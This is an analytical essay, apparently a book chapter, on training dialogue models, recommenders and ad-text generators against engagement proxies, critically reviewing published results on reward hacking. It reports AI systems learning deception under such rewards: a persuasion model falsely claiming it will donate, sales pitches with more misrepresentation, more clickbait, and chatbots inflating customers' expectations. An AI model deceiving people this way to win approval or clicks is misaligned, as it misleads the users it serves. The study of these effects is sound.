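Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, based the reward on how a simulated conversation ended rather than on the next reply. They trained one model to give emotional support and another to persuade people to donate to charity. In the first task, engagement meant that the simulated user had expressed all their negative thoughts and feelings. In the second, it was the amount the simulated user agreed to give, up to $2.

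The team used a tree search to try several replies at each point in a conversation, continuing each branch with the simulated user to see which replies led to engagement. They fitted a reward model to the resulting preference pairs and used it to rank further pairs of replies, written for contexts from the original training dialogues. They then ran DPO on both sets. An error in the simulated user could therefore enter the first set directly and the second through the reward model.

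The evaluation used 128 conversations with simulated users. The engagement rate in emotional support rose from 64 to 80 per cent, and the average donation rose from $0.58 to $1.29. Simulated users supplied both the training signal and the main result, much as LLMKT did for the tutor. In one of the published pairs, the preferred reply has the persuading model falsely claim that it will donate $2 itself and invite the user to do the same, while the rejected reply is a polite acknowledgement. The reward depends only on the donation, so it does not penalise the false claim.

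Wang, Song and colleagues also tested the emotional-support model with people. Three research assistants preferred it to the version before DPO. In a week-long study with five participants and 19 usable conversations, it averaged 7.4 out of 10 for supportiveness, compared with 7.0 for the earlier version. They report no test of the persuasion model asking real people for money.

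## Recommenders trained on predicted engagement

Scarlatos and colleagues never tested their tutor on real students. But a video app can test a new policy on millions of people and measure within days whether they watch more. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with hundreds of millions of daily users, did this with a recommender trained by DPO. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *OneRec* how they built it.

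### A model that writes in video codes

Large recommenders usually have fast models that pick candidates from the catalogue and slower, more accurate models that rank them. OneRec replaces these stages with a single transformer, which takes 256 videos from a user's history and generates a session of five videos to show next.

OneRec identifies each video by three codes. To create them, the engineers turn each video's content into a list of numbers and sort these lists into 8,192 clusters, which give the first code. They then subtract the centre of each video's cluster from its list, sort what remains into another 8,192 clusters to get the second code, and repeat this step to get the third. OneRec predicts the codes one at a time, as a language model predicts words.

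Unlike a language model, OneRec has a vocabulary of video codes and is trained on viewing records, so nobody can give it instructions in words. DPO still works because computing its loss requires only the probability of each session.

Before DPO, the model learned to imitate logged sessions that met certain standards, such as the user watching at least five videos or liking and sharing some of them. Kuaishou's older multi-stage system produced most of the log, so the reference policy imitates that system's more successful sessions.

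### Best and worst of 128

A user sees only one session per request, so the log contains no pairs of sessions for the same request. Deng and colleagues therefore fitted a reward model to the log. The model compares each video with the user's past behaviour, accounts for the other videos in the session, and predicts four outcomes: session watch time, viewing, following a creator and liking. Training uses the same yes-or-no loss as LLMKT in the tutoring study, summed over the four outcomes. The paper gives no formula for combining the four predictions into the single score that ranks sessions.

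To build a pair, OneRec generates 128 sessions for one user by beam search, which extends many partial sequences at once and keeps only the most probable after each new code. The reward model scores all 128, and the highest- and lowest-scoring sessions form the pair. Beam search limits how unusual the candidates can be because it returns only sessions that are fairly probable under the current model, but picking the top score out of 128 still favours sessions that the reward model overrates.

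The model at round $t$ generates the sessions and also serves as the reference policy. Training on its pairs produces the model for round $t+1$, which generates the next sessions and becomes the next reference. As in Sun and colleagues' experiments, the moving reference lets the policy travel further over many rounds. An imitation loss on logged sessions, $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NTP}}$, provides a separate anchor:

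$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NTP}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}.$$

Only 1 per cent of training examples get the DPO term, and the rest use imitation alone. When the team varied the share from 1 to 5 per cent, the smallest share achieved on average 95 per cent of the best performance, with a fifth of the computation used for the largest. However, the reward model also measured that performance.

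### Predicted likes and real watch time

The same problem affects the main offline comparison, because Deng and colleagues used the pre-trained reward model to grade the sessions. The table shows the mean and maximum scores that model gave for watch time and likes. TIGER is an earlier generative recommender that predicts one item at a time.

| Model (1 billion parameters) | Watch time, mean | Watch time, maximum | Likes, mean | Likes, maximum |
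|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER | 0.0873 | 0.1368 | 0.0323 | 0.0579 |
| OneRec before DPO | 0.0991 | 0.1529 | 0.0360 | 0.0660 |
| OneRec, standard DPO | 0.1014 | 0.1595 | 0.0351 | 0.0644 |
| OneRec, iterative DPO | 0.1025 | 0.1933 | 0.0397 | 0.1203 |

The iterative method raised the mean score for likes by 10 per cent and the maximum by 82 per cent. Training on the best of 128 sessions should raise the extreme scores most, but these are also the scores most likely to contain errors. The table shows that DPO raised the proxy reward, but it doesn't measure whether users liked the videos more.

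Kuaishou ran a live A/B test on 1 per cent of its main traffic, comparing OneRec with the existing system. The billion-parameter model increased total watch time by 1.21 per cent without DPO and by 1.68 per cent with it, so about 0.47 percentage points came from preference training and the rest from the new model. The paper doesn't report the length of the test or any margins of error.

This test is much better evidence than the offline table, because real watch time would not have risen if DPO had only exploited errors in the reward model. But the test measures roughly what the reward model predicts, so it checks the model's predictions but not whether the model was trained to predict the right thing.

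Average viewing time per video rose by 6.56 per cent, far more than total watch time did. If both figures cover the same views, people watched about 4.6 per cent fewer videos. They may have found more videos they wanted to finish, or OneRec may have shown them longer ones.

Deng and colleagues also acknowledge that the live results had "limitations in interactive indicators, such as likes", without giving figures. The reward model had predicted the largest gain for likes. This looks like overoptimisation, but the live comparison was with the older system, not with OneRec before DPO, so the weakness in likes could predate preference training.

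### From predicted scores to real play time

Engineers traditionally combined predictions of clicks, likes, comments and watch time into a reward with hand-tuned weights. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a replacement called the P-Score, which comes from a neural network that learns from all the recorded outcomes together how to combine the predictions for each user. Engineers still set how much each outcome counts in training.

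The team also replaced DPO with reinforcement learning. The model generated 512 videos per user for 1 per cent of users. Training then raised the probability of videos with above-average P-Scores and lowered the probability of the rest. The team dropped the KL penalty because imitation training continued alongside reinforcement learning and kept the model stable.

Three codes with 8,192 values each allow about 550 billion possible names, far more than the number of videos, so most of these names don't match a video. Reinforcement learning made the model produce such invalid names much more often. According to the report, lowering the probability of a poor video shifts most of that probability to the video that is already most probable, which leaves other real videos almost as improbable as invalid names. A small extra reward for valid names addressed the problem. Nothing suggests that the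 P-Score was higher for invalid names, so this was a side effect of optimisation, not reward hacking.

The deployed system handled about a quarter of requests. Time spent in the app rose by 0.54 per cent on Kuaishou and 1.24 per cent on Kuaishou Lite. The report also mentions significant gains in users' seven-day "lifetime", a measure closer to retention than watch time is.

Two months later, *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) named reward hacking as a weakness of relying only on a reward model. It defines reward hacking as the policy exploiting patterns or biases in the reward model without real improvement, but does not measure how often this happened. As a remedy, it proposes a reward based on how long people actually played each video.

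Long videos naturally get more play time, so the new reward compares each video with others of similar length that the same user has watched:

$$q_i=\frac{\text{similar-length videos the user played no longer than video } i}{\text{all similar-length videos the user played}}.$$

Suppose a user has played twenty videos that are each about a minute long. If she watches a new one for at least as long as she watched seventeen of them, it scores 0.85. Videos in the top quarter of a training batch get an advantage of $+1$, those that a user explicitly disliked get $-1$, and the rest aren't used in training.

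Kuaishou compared three ways of training V2 in live tests. The table shows percentage changes on the main app relative to the first OneRec.

| Outcome | Reward model | Real play time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.269 | +0.299 | +0.283 |
| Likes | +6.552 | +2.435 | +7.010 |
| Comments | +15.472 | +0.944 | +8.763 |
| Forwards | +12.024 | +0.803 | +5.270 |

The reward-model version did almost as well as the play-time version on time in the app and much better on everything else in the table. A policy that had exploited its reward model should have done badly with real users, so this is weak evidence of reward hacking at best. The comparison is also noisy. The report describes the play-time version as identical to one in an earlier test, which gained 0.227 per cent in app time and 6.392 per cent in comments. The play-time version's two app-time results differ by more than the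 gap between it and the reward-model version. Its two comment results differ by over 5 percentage points, though the reward-model version's lead in comments is larger than that.

The earlier test shows more clearly the risk of using play time as a target. When the team trained only on real play times from videos that the older system had shown, watch time on the main app rose by 1.054 per cent, but comments fell by 4.982 per cent and the number of videos viewed fell by 0.901 per cent. When the team added videos that OneRec itself had recommended, both comments and videos viewed rose, but watch time rose by only 0.648 per cent.

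Rewards from user feedback remove one source of error, the reward model's mistakes about videos that people have seen. V2's report argues that these rewards avoid reward hacking, but play time is still a proxy. An hour of watching leaves the same record whether the viewer enjoyed it or regrets it.

Kuaishou still uses learned rewards. *OneMall* (2026), which covers the company's shopping recommender, describes a reward that combines several of the ranking model's predictions. The team tried both DPO and reinforcement learning on 2 per cent of the training samples.

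### A gate on the reward

*GenRec* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese online retailer JD.com, reports a more direct test of reward hacking. The researchers started from Qwen2.5, an open language model, and trained it further on product codes from about 560 million sequences of user activity. Their main version has 3 billion parameters. The behaviour policy was whatever filled JD's recommendation pages during the month of logging.

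Their reward model predicts a preference score between 0 and 1 for each product the policy generates. They found that the policy could produce codes for real products that scored reasonably well but had nothing to do with the user's interests. To prevent this, they multiplied the score by a gate:

$$r_i=\mathbb 1[s_i>\tau]\cdot r_i^{\mathrm{pref}}.$$

The reward is zero unless $s_i$ exceeds a small threshold $\tau$. The paper calls this a relevance gate but does not define $s_i$, which makes the result hard to reproduce. Under another rule, any product the user actually clicked or ordered receives the highest reward in its group.

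They tested the gate with two forms of reinforcement learning. Plain GRPO is closely related to the Dr.GRPO method described earlier, and GRPO-SR adds an imitation loss on products that users clicked or ordered.

| Version | Hit rate in top 50 | Highest reward among 50 | Invalid codes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.7192 | 0.1776 | 4.96 |
| Plain GRPO, no gate | 0.6975 | 0.1797 | 1.75 |
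| Plain GRPO, gate | 0.7248 | 0.1861 | 6.03 |
| GRPO-SR, no gate | 0.7016 | 0.1813 | 1.96 |
| GRPO-SR, gate | 0.7438 | 0.1892 | 2.68 |

Without the gate, both methods raised the reward above its starting value, while the hit rate fell below where it started. If the hit rate measures true quality, this fits the definition of overoptimisation. Zou and colleagues call it a clear sign of reward hacking.

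The ungated versions trained directly on the preference score, yet the gated versions scored higher on it. A policy that had learned to exploit the reward model should have scored highest. The gate may have helped mainly by making training more effective, for example by removing misleading rewards early on. The paper also counts the change in invalid codes as part of the damage, but the ungated versions produced fewer of them, which is an improvement.

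Each offline metric can detect only some failures. The reward column shows whether training raised the proxy. The share of invalid codes shows how often the policy fails to name a real product, but a policy can name real products almost every time and still recommend the wrong ones.

The hit rate measures whether the 50 suggestions included a product the user later interacted with in the log. It doesn't depend on the reward model, so it can reveal when a policy has drifted towards irrelevant products. But a user can't click on a product that the old system never showed, so a good new suggestion counts as a miss. GRPO-SR has an advantage on this metric because it trains the policy to imitate logged clicks and orders.

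JD then tested two models on its homepage for one month, giving 10 per cent of traffic to the model as it was before reinforcement learning and another 10 per cent to the gated GRPO-SR version. Compared with the existing system, the model without reinforcement learning increased clicks by 8.5 per cent and transactions by 7.3 per cent, while the gated version increased them by 9.5 and 8.7 per cent. Zou and colleagues report that both models' gains over the existing system were statistically significant, but do not report a test of the difference between the two models.

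If the reward model had overrated products nobody wants, live clicks would reveal it. Transactions are a stricter test, since people may click on a misleading picture without buying anything. Neither measures whether customers were happy with what they bought or came back the following season. JD did not run a live test without the gate, so all the evidence that the gate matters is offline.

### Scoring whole lists

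Yan and Li (2025), in *ReAlign*, make use of the size of score differences, which OneRec's DPO pairs discard. Working at the finance company Intuit Credit Karma, they trained a model to arrange a short list of candidates. Its reward adds up the value of each item, weighted by the chance that the user scrolls far enough to see it:

$$r(u,L)=\sum_{t} p(t\mid u,L)\,v(u,I_t),\qquad p(t\mid u,L)=\prod_{j<t}\big(1-h(j\mid u,L)\big),$$

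where $h(j\mid u,L)$ is the chance of leaving at position $j$. If one user in five leaves at each position, 64 per cent reach the third item. A strong item therefore earns less if the items above it drive people away.

For each user, the method collects recommendation lists from the log, the current policy and other ranking methods. It subtracts the group's average reward from each list's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and trains the policy to match the resulting preferences across the whole group. This cancels any error that raises or lowers every list's reward by the same amount, but not an error that affects only one list.

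Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate tiny differences. Three lists with rewards of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 have the same values after this step as lists with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the target gives the top list about 72 per cent of the probability in both cases. When the candidates are nearly equal, the policy may learn mostly noise.

On KuaiRand, a public dataset from Kuaishou, this training raised NDCG, a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, from 0.831 to 0.855. Unstandardised rewards gave 0.853, so standardising made little difference. KuaiRand suits this kind of test because Kuaishou inserted some videos at random, so the log includes examples that no recommender selected. Yan and Li did not run a live test and leave delayed outcomes to future work.

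Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* that systems like OneRec learn to agree with their reward models rather than to optimise long-term reward. They trained a music recommender on the discounted sum of rewards over a whole listening session. Each track earns 1 point for a like and up to 0.1 for how much of it the user heard. A like ten tracks later counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The policy did better than simpler ones in estimates from logged data. However, a listening session is much shorter than the period over which a service keeps or loses a user.

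### Looking for early signs of retention

Pinterest wants people to keep coming back, so Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour within a session that predicts this. They studied rarely active users who became regular ones, and found that saving items was a better sign of this change than clicking. They required a useful signal to correlate with later return, be visible during or soon after a session, and remain predictive after accounting for other signals. They started with 174 features and combined them into about a thousand candidate signals.

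Once the analysis allowed for how much people browsed, those who glanced at many categories tended to return less, while those who engaged closely with several tended to return more. A separate analysis linked deeper actions to longer sessions. People went on to view an average of 4.45 further screens of recommendations from the home page alone, compared with 7.80 after opening and saving an item there. They also came back sooner after longer sessions. Wang and colleagues note that all of these findings are observational.

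They turned the findings into three rewards. The first adds up valuable actions later in the session, such as saves, downloads and screenshots:

$$R_{\mathrm{deep}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,i-1}r_i.$$

Here $r_i$ is the value of the action at step $i$, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later actions. If $\gamma=0.9$ and saves and downloads are each worth 1, a save at the first step and a download at the third add up to $1+0.81=1.81$.

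Another reward penalises shallow views, in which the user opens an item, leaves almost at once and does nothing valuable afterwards. The remaining reward favours engagement with items unlike any of the user's established interests. The team represents items and interests as vectors and counts an item as new if its cosine similarity to every interest is below 0.6.

The Pinterest team added outputs to its ranker that predict the first two rewards, and gave each a weight in the final ranking score. For new interests, the team doubled the weight of the relevant training examples. The ranker does not use preference pairs, though the same signals could also be used to label pairs for DPO.

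The home-page tests received 1.5 per cent of traffic and lasted three to four weeks. A "successful session" is one with at least one meaningful action, such as a save, search or download.

| Reward | Successful sessions | Total time | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.36% | +0.10% | Weekly active users +0.1% |
| Penalty for shallow views | +0.16% | +0.35% | Unsuccessful sessions −0.40% |
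| New interests | +0.10% | +0.15% | Weekly users with two or more interests +0.18% |

The increase in successful sessions is partly circular evidence, since saves and downloads count towards both the reward and the result. Weekly active users are better evidence because people have to come back to be counted. That gain is small, and a test of a few weeks can't show whether it lasts for months.

The penalty for shallow views nearly failed in its first version, which counted any view under one second as shallow. Overall results on the home page improved, but longer measurement showed engagement and retention declining among less active users. The change had also drawn activity away from other parts of the service. It would have passed a brief test that measured only home-page totals.

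The team found that for less active users, the chance of a valuable later action rose sharply at around half a second instead of one second. They lowered the threshold for this group and retuned the penalty's weight. In the next month-long test, the trends in daily and weekly active users were positive for both groups. This is an unusually clear record of a proxy that looked good at first but harmed the long-run objective. The team caught the problem by continuing to measure retention.

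### When a predictor becomes a target

A signal can predict retention without causing it. Suppose 20 per cent of a service's users are planning a project, such as redecorating a room. They save items often and return 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for everyone else. For simplicity, assume that nothing the service shows affects whether people return.

Now the service optimises for saves and learns to show attractive pictures that people save on impulse.

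| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Planners who save | 50% | 50% |
| Others who save | 5% | 30% |
| All users who save | 14% | 34% |
| Savers who return | 49% | 32% |
| Non-savers who return | 25% | 26% |
| All users who return | 28% | 28% |

Under the old policy, savers were about twice as likely to return as non-savers. After the change, overall retention stays at 28 per cent, because the extra saves come from people who had no plans to return. An analyst who assumed that the old return rates would hold would have predicted 33 per cent. If the impulse pictures also displaced items the planners needed, retention would fall while saves rose.

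Pinterest's screening reduces this problem by comparing each user with their own recent habits, which removes fixed differences between people but not the effects of changes in a user's life. Someone who starts planning a wedding, for example, will probably save more that day and return more the next week, whatever Pinterest recommends. The study looked for users who suddenly go from rare to regular activity, and that group may include many such people.

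The live tests are a better guide because Pinterest changed the recommendations and measured what followed. The small rise in weekly active users suggests that rewarding deeper sessions helped at the weight tested. A weight ten times larger might not help more, because even a signal that causes people to return can lose its value if the policy learns easier ways to produce it.

Wang and colleagues recognise that fixed signals can become outdated as users' interests change. Their system computes rewards directly from recent activity and has cut the time to test a new reward from about three weeks to two days. They argue that this keeps the rewards in line with current behaviour. Recent data will show which items now lead to saves, but the ranker will still favour those items even if saves no longer lead people to return. To check whether saves still have that effect, the team would have to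 repeat the screening under the new policy and keep a random group of users on the old one long enough to compare how many people in each group return.

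## Advertising text trained on click records

Meta, Facebook's owner, trained a language model called AdLlama to write advertisements and rewarded it for clicks, because few ad views lead to the sales that advertisers want. Pinterest, by contrast, could measure within weeks whether its users came back. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe AdLlama and its live test in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. They acknowledge that the click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, is a proxy for purchases, which are too sparse to give a clear signal.

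AdLlama works inside a tool for creating ads. An advertiser types a text, the model suggests rewrites, and the advertiser decides which to use, with at most five versions per ad. The decision policy therefore chooses which rewrites to suggest.

### Comparing texts by their clicks

Before the tool existed, Meta let advertisers supply several human-written texts for one ad, with the same image, title and targeting, and recorded how each text performed. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views, paired texts from the same ad, and marked the text with the higher click rate in each pair as preferred. This gave about 7 million pairs.

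They fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the pairs, and it ranked about 57 per cent of held-out pairs correctly. They also tried predicting each text's click rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

Noise in the labels explains part of this low figure. Suppose two texts have true click rates of 3.0 and 3.2 per cent and get 2,000 views each. The better text will get more clicks only about 64 per cent of the time, so even a perfect model would often disagree with the label.

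Jiang and colleagues attribute differences in click rate directly to the text because the rest of the ad was identical, but the audiences may have differed. According to Social Media Today's *Facebook Adds New Optimize Text Per Person Option*, Facebook's system can choose which version each user sees based on that user's behaviour. Suppose half of all users click on 5 per cent of ads and the other half on 1 per cent, whatever the text. If the frequent clickers make up 60 per cent of one text's audience and 40 per cent of another's, the click rates will be 3.4 and 2.6 per cent, and the reward model will learn that the first text is better.

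Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, warn about this problem in advertisers' own experiments. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured it in 181,890 A/B tests on Meta's platforms. Across many characteristics, 22 per cent of the differences between audiences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap. MarTech's *Responsive ads come to Facebook with Multiple Text Optimization* notes that ads with several texts are a separate feature from A/B tests. The imbalance in AdLlama's training data could therefore be larger or smaller than in those tests.

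### Reinforcement learning or preference pairs

The reference policy was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Meta had fine-tuned to imitate rewrites by a larger Llama model and by human contractors. Jiang and colleagues trained it further with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Gao and colleagues used. The model wrote new ad texts, the reward model scored them, and training maximised the usual reward minus a KL penalty. The team also subtracted a length penalty because the model tended to write overly long texts.

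Even with both penalties, the model overoptimised the reward. After a certain number of steps, the texts became irrelevant or repetitive while the reward score kept rising. The team gives no figures for this decline. To decide when to stop training, they monitored it with a second reward model, fitted to a different part of the data, and asked people to compare a small number of texts. Both reward models would share any error caused by differences in audience.

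The team could have turned the reward model's scores into DPO pairs, as OneRec did, instead of using PPO, but the pairs would not have recorded how far apart the scores were. If two rewrites score 1.0 and 3.0 and $\beta=1$, the PPO objective without the length penalty multiplies the odds of the better one relative to the other by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If they score 1.0 and 1.2, the factor is only about 1.2. The DPO pair would be the same in both cases. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the gap, but it also gives the policy more chances to exploit the reward model.

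Both routes lose information at the first step, because the click pairs don't record how large a text's lead was or how many views it was based on. Chen, Ren and colleagues at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba restored some of this information in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025). They trained a model to write product titles for ads. They considered click data too delayed and noisy for a separate reward model, so they applied DPO directly to pairs from a live test.

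The test covered 200,000 products, each with one human-written title and five generated ones. Every generated title with a higher click rate than the human one formed a pair with it. The team weighted each pair's DPO loss by

$$w = 2.5\times\frac{\Delta}{\Delta_{\max}}\times c,$$

where $\Delta$ is the generated title's lead in click rate and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest such lead for the same product. The confidence $c$ is 1 if a parallel test with identical settings gave the same order, and 0.5 otherwise.

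In two-week live tests on a million other products, titles from plain DPO had a 3.48 per cent higher click rate than human-written ones. The gain was 3.79 per cent with the confidence weight and 4.76 per cent with both weights. The paper reports no margins of error. The weights do not filter out all the noise. If two titles are equally good, the parallel test will still agree with the first test half the time, and the luckiest title for each product always gets the full factor of 2.5 for its lead.

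After the team deployed the model on all traffic, its titles raised the click rate by 1.11 per cent and revenue per thousand views by 1.02 per cent compared with human titles. If advertisers pay by the click, the platform's revenue rises with clicks whether or not shoppers buy more.

### The live test

Meta tested AdLlama from 16 February to 25 April 2024. It randomly assigned 17,217 US advertisers to AdLlama and another 17,632 to the imitation model that AdLlama was trained from. Jiang and colleagues added up each advertiser's results across all the ads it created during the test that were meant to prompt a direct response, such as a click or purchase. These ads had about 640,000 text versions, including versions people wrote themselves.

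| Outcome | Imitation model | AdLlama | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate, adjusted | about 3.1% | about 3.3% | +6.7% (0.7% to 13.2%) |
| Click-through rate, unadjusted | 3.04% | 3.44% | +13% |
| Text versions per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 | +3.1 (2.1 to 4.1) |
| Ads per advertiser | not given | not given | +0.04 (−0.33 to 0.41) |

The main result, a 6.7 per cent increase in the click rate, comes from a regression that accounts for each advertiser's earlier click rate, industry, budget and other characteristics. The estimated effect on the logarithm of the click rate was 0.0651, with a standard error of 0.0299 and a p-value of 0.03, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no increase to one of about 13 per cent.

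The unadjusted gain is twice as large as the adjusted one. It is calculated from each group's total clicks divided by its total views, so the biggest advertisers dominate it. Some of the biggest advertisers in the AdLlama group may already have had higher click rates, and the regression would adjust for that difference.

### What random assignment settles

Random assignment makes it unlikely that better advertisers or more attractive products explain the gain, and the two groups showed no statistically significant differences at the start. The flaws in the training data don't undermine the result either. The reward model may have learned partly from differences in audience, but advertisers randomly assigned to receive AdLlama still got more clicks per view.

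Advertisers with AdLlama also used more versions of each ad, and Facebook's system could choose among them, so the test doesn't show that each text was more appealing. Suppose the click rates of an ad's versions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of a tenth of the mean. If the system always found the best version, going from three versions to four would raise the click rate by nearly 2 per cent without any improvement in the writing. The test also doesn't show that AdLlama writes better than people, since it compared AdLlama with another language model.

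The gain might also shrink if every advertiser used AdLlama. Ads from both groups competed for the same users' attention, so some of the extra clicks may have come at other advertisers' expense. The number of views per advertiser did not detectably change, so it is less likely that AdLlama's ads simply displaced others.

Jiang and colleagues call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they report neither spending nor sales. Suppose the click rate rises from 3.1 to 3.3 per cent, but the new texts attract more people who are only curious, so the share of clicks that end in a purchase falls from 5 to 4.6 per cent. Purchases per thousand views then fall from 1.55 to 1.52.

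Meta measures purchases and other "conversions" elsewhere. Meta (2026) reported that a new system for ranking ads on Instagram increased the click rate by 5 per cent and conversions by 3 per cent for targeted users. That system selects ads instead of writing them, so the figures are little guide to AdLlama's effects, but they show that click rates and conversions can change by different amounts.

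A better test of sales would be Meta's Lift test, which randomly splits users into two groups, withholds a campaign from one, and counts purchases in both. Burtch and colleagues examined 3,204 of these tests and found no meaningful differences between the users in the two groups. Meta could run Lift tests for advertisers using each model and compare how many extra purchases their ads produced.

Measuring users' trust would require a different design. Meta randomised advertisers, so the same person could see ads from both groups. If AdLlama's texts made people more suspicious of advertising, they might click less on everyone's ads, and comparing advertisers would miss most of the harm. Meta would need to show some users ads from only one group and follow them for months. It would also need a longer test to learn whether advertisers stayed with the service, for the same reasons retention was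 hard to judge at Pinterest.

### Advertisers choose the final text

AdLlama's suggestions reach users only if an advertiser accepts them. Write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the chance that the model suggests text $y$ and $a(x,y)$ for the chance that the advertiser then uses it. Ignoring edits, the texts that go live follow the distribution

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)\,a(x,y')}.$$

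Suppose 20 per cent of suggested texts are faulty and advertisers use half of the sound ones. If the faulty texts are repetitive nonsense, advertisers might use only 5 per cent of them, and nonsense would make up about 2 per cent of live texts. But if they are exaggerations that look likely to sell, advertisers might use 60 per cent of them, and exaggerations would make up about 23 per cent of live texts, more than their 20 per cent share of the suggestions.

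The human step therefore protects well against overoptimisation that advertisers can see and don't want. They know their products and can spot false claims that the reward model can't check. But their interests differ from users', and an advertiser who wants clicks has some reason to keep misleading text that gets them.

Advertisers' choices also complicate measurement, because the live test evaluated them together with the model and Facebook's delivery system. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to launch the tool, but it can't show how often AdLlama suggests unsuitable text. Rejected texts have no click records, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how often advertisers accepted a suggestion. If Meta trained the next reward model on live results, that model would also lack data on the kinds of text advertisers usually reject.

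Jiang and colleagues interpret the 18.5 per cent increase in versions as a sign that advertisers were more satisfied with the suggestions. This is plausible, since the number of ads stayed the same and the models were assigned at random. But advertisers may add text for other reasons. Jon Loomer's *How Many Primary Text Variations Should You Provide?* describes a message in Meta's software that labels an ad "partially optimized" until it has three versions. Both groups presumably saw such messages, so they don't explain the whole difference, but an advertiser might accept a passable rewrite to make the message go away.

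For future models, Jiang and colleagues suggest weighting the click rate by the chance that an advertiser will select the text. This would discourage suggestions that nobody uses. But it would add a second proxy, because the model would also learn what appeals to advertisers when they skim a list.

### Clickbait and false claims

None of AdLlama's safeguards specifically targets misleading text or clickbait, although the KL penalty, the length penalty and the choice of stopping point may reduce both indirectly. The paper reports no measurement of either, and experiments with similar rewards suggest that Meta should have checked for them.

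In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) rewarded a headline generator for sensationalism as judged by a classifier. Maximising this noisy score produced unnatural phrases, so they balanced it with ordinary imitation training. More recently, *From What Works to Why It Works* used headlines from randomised A/B tests. Standard fine-tuning on the results raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7 to 43.7 per cent. Sudhir's slides on the same approach, *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (2026), report that plain DPO made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common. The headlines came from the website Upworthy, which showed them to readers at random, so differences in audience can't explain the result.

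Noise may have contributed. Sudhir's example of a better headline got 26 clicks and the other headline got 19, each from about 3,000 views. The slide attributes the 38 per cent higher click rate to the framing, but a difference of seven clicks could easily be chance.

The proposed remedy is to give the model written hypotheses about why people engage with a headline, such as curiosity or a clear protagonist, and keep those that improve its output across the training data. Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines 38 per cent of the time, against 31.5 per cent for standard fine-tuning. Clickbait and exaggeration also fell. Penalising clickbait directly did not improve every measure at once.

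False claims are a more serious problem than lurid wording. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches for electronics, using the choices of simulated customers as feedback. GPT-4o then checked each pitch against the product description. The table shows how often simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch over the original model's, with an even split counted as zero.

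| Model and training | Change in win rate (points) | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, imitating preferred pitches | +6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, also predicting customers' comments | +5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, imitating preferred pitches | +0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, also predicting customers' comments | +0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% |

Misrepresentation rose in every row, but from a low base. The largest increase was about five more pitches across 1,024 test products. The rise was greatest where sales barely improved, which does not fit a simple trade of honesty for sales. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods.

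In a separate check, people preferred the second Llama model's pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so its advantage extended beyond simulated customers. A similar audit of AdLlama would be fairly simple, because every rewrite starts from an advertiser's text. Reviewers who didn't know which model had written a rewrite could mark any claim that wasn't in the advertiser's text, both in the full set of suggestions and in those that advertisers chose.

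## Assistants trained on immediate user approval

Customers usually rate a shopping chatbot before they make a purchase. For example, a customer asks which television to buy, gets an answer and rates the conversation before the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *RLHS* that chatbots trained on such ratings learned to make customers expect a good purchase, whether or not they got one. The decision policy here chooses the chatbot's replies. The proxy reward is the customer's approval at the end of the conversation, and the long-run objective is a purchase that meets the customer's needs.

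### Expected value and realised value

In the main experiment, an online shop offers three versions of a product, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see all the details, but the customer has to ask for them. The customer needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television.

Write $z$ for the customer's state of mind after the conversation, including their beliefs about the products. Let $U(s,z)$ be the average value of what they then do if the facts are $s$. An immediate rating reflects the value the customer expects, which Liang and colleagues call the foresight value:

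$$V_{\text{fore}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big],$$

where $b$ is the customer's own belief about the facts. The hindsight value replaces that belief with a distribution $P$ that does not depend on the conversation:

$$V_{\text{hind}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big].$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$V_{\text{fore}}(z)-V_{\text{hind}}(z)=\sum_s\big[b(s\mid z)-P(s)\big]\,U(s,z).$$

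The chatbot's reply changes $z$. The reply can raise the hindsight value only by leading the customer to a better decision, but it can raise the foresight value just by making good outcomes seem more likely. Training on immediate ratings rewards both kinds of reply.

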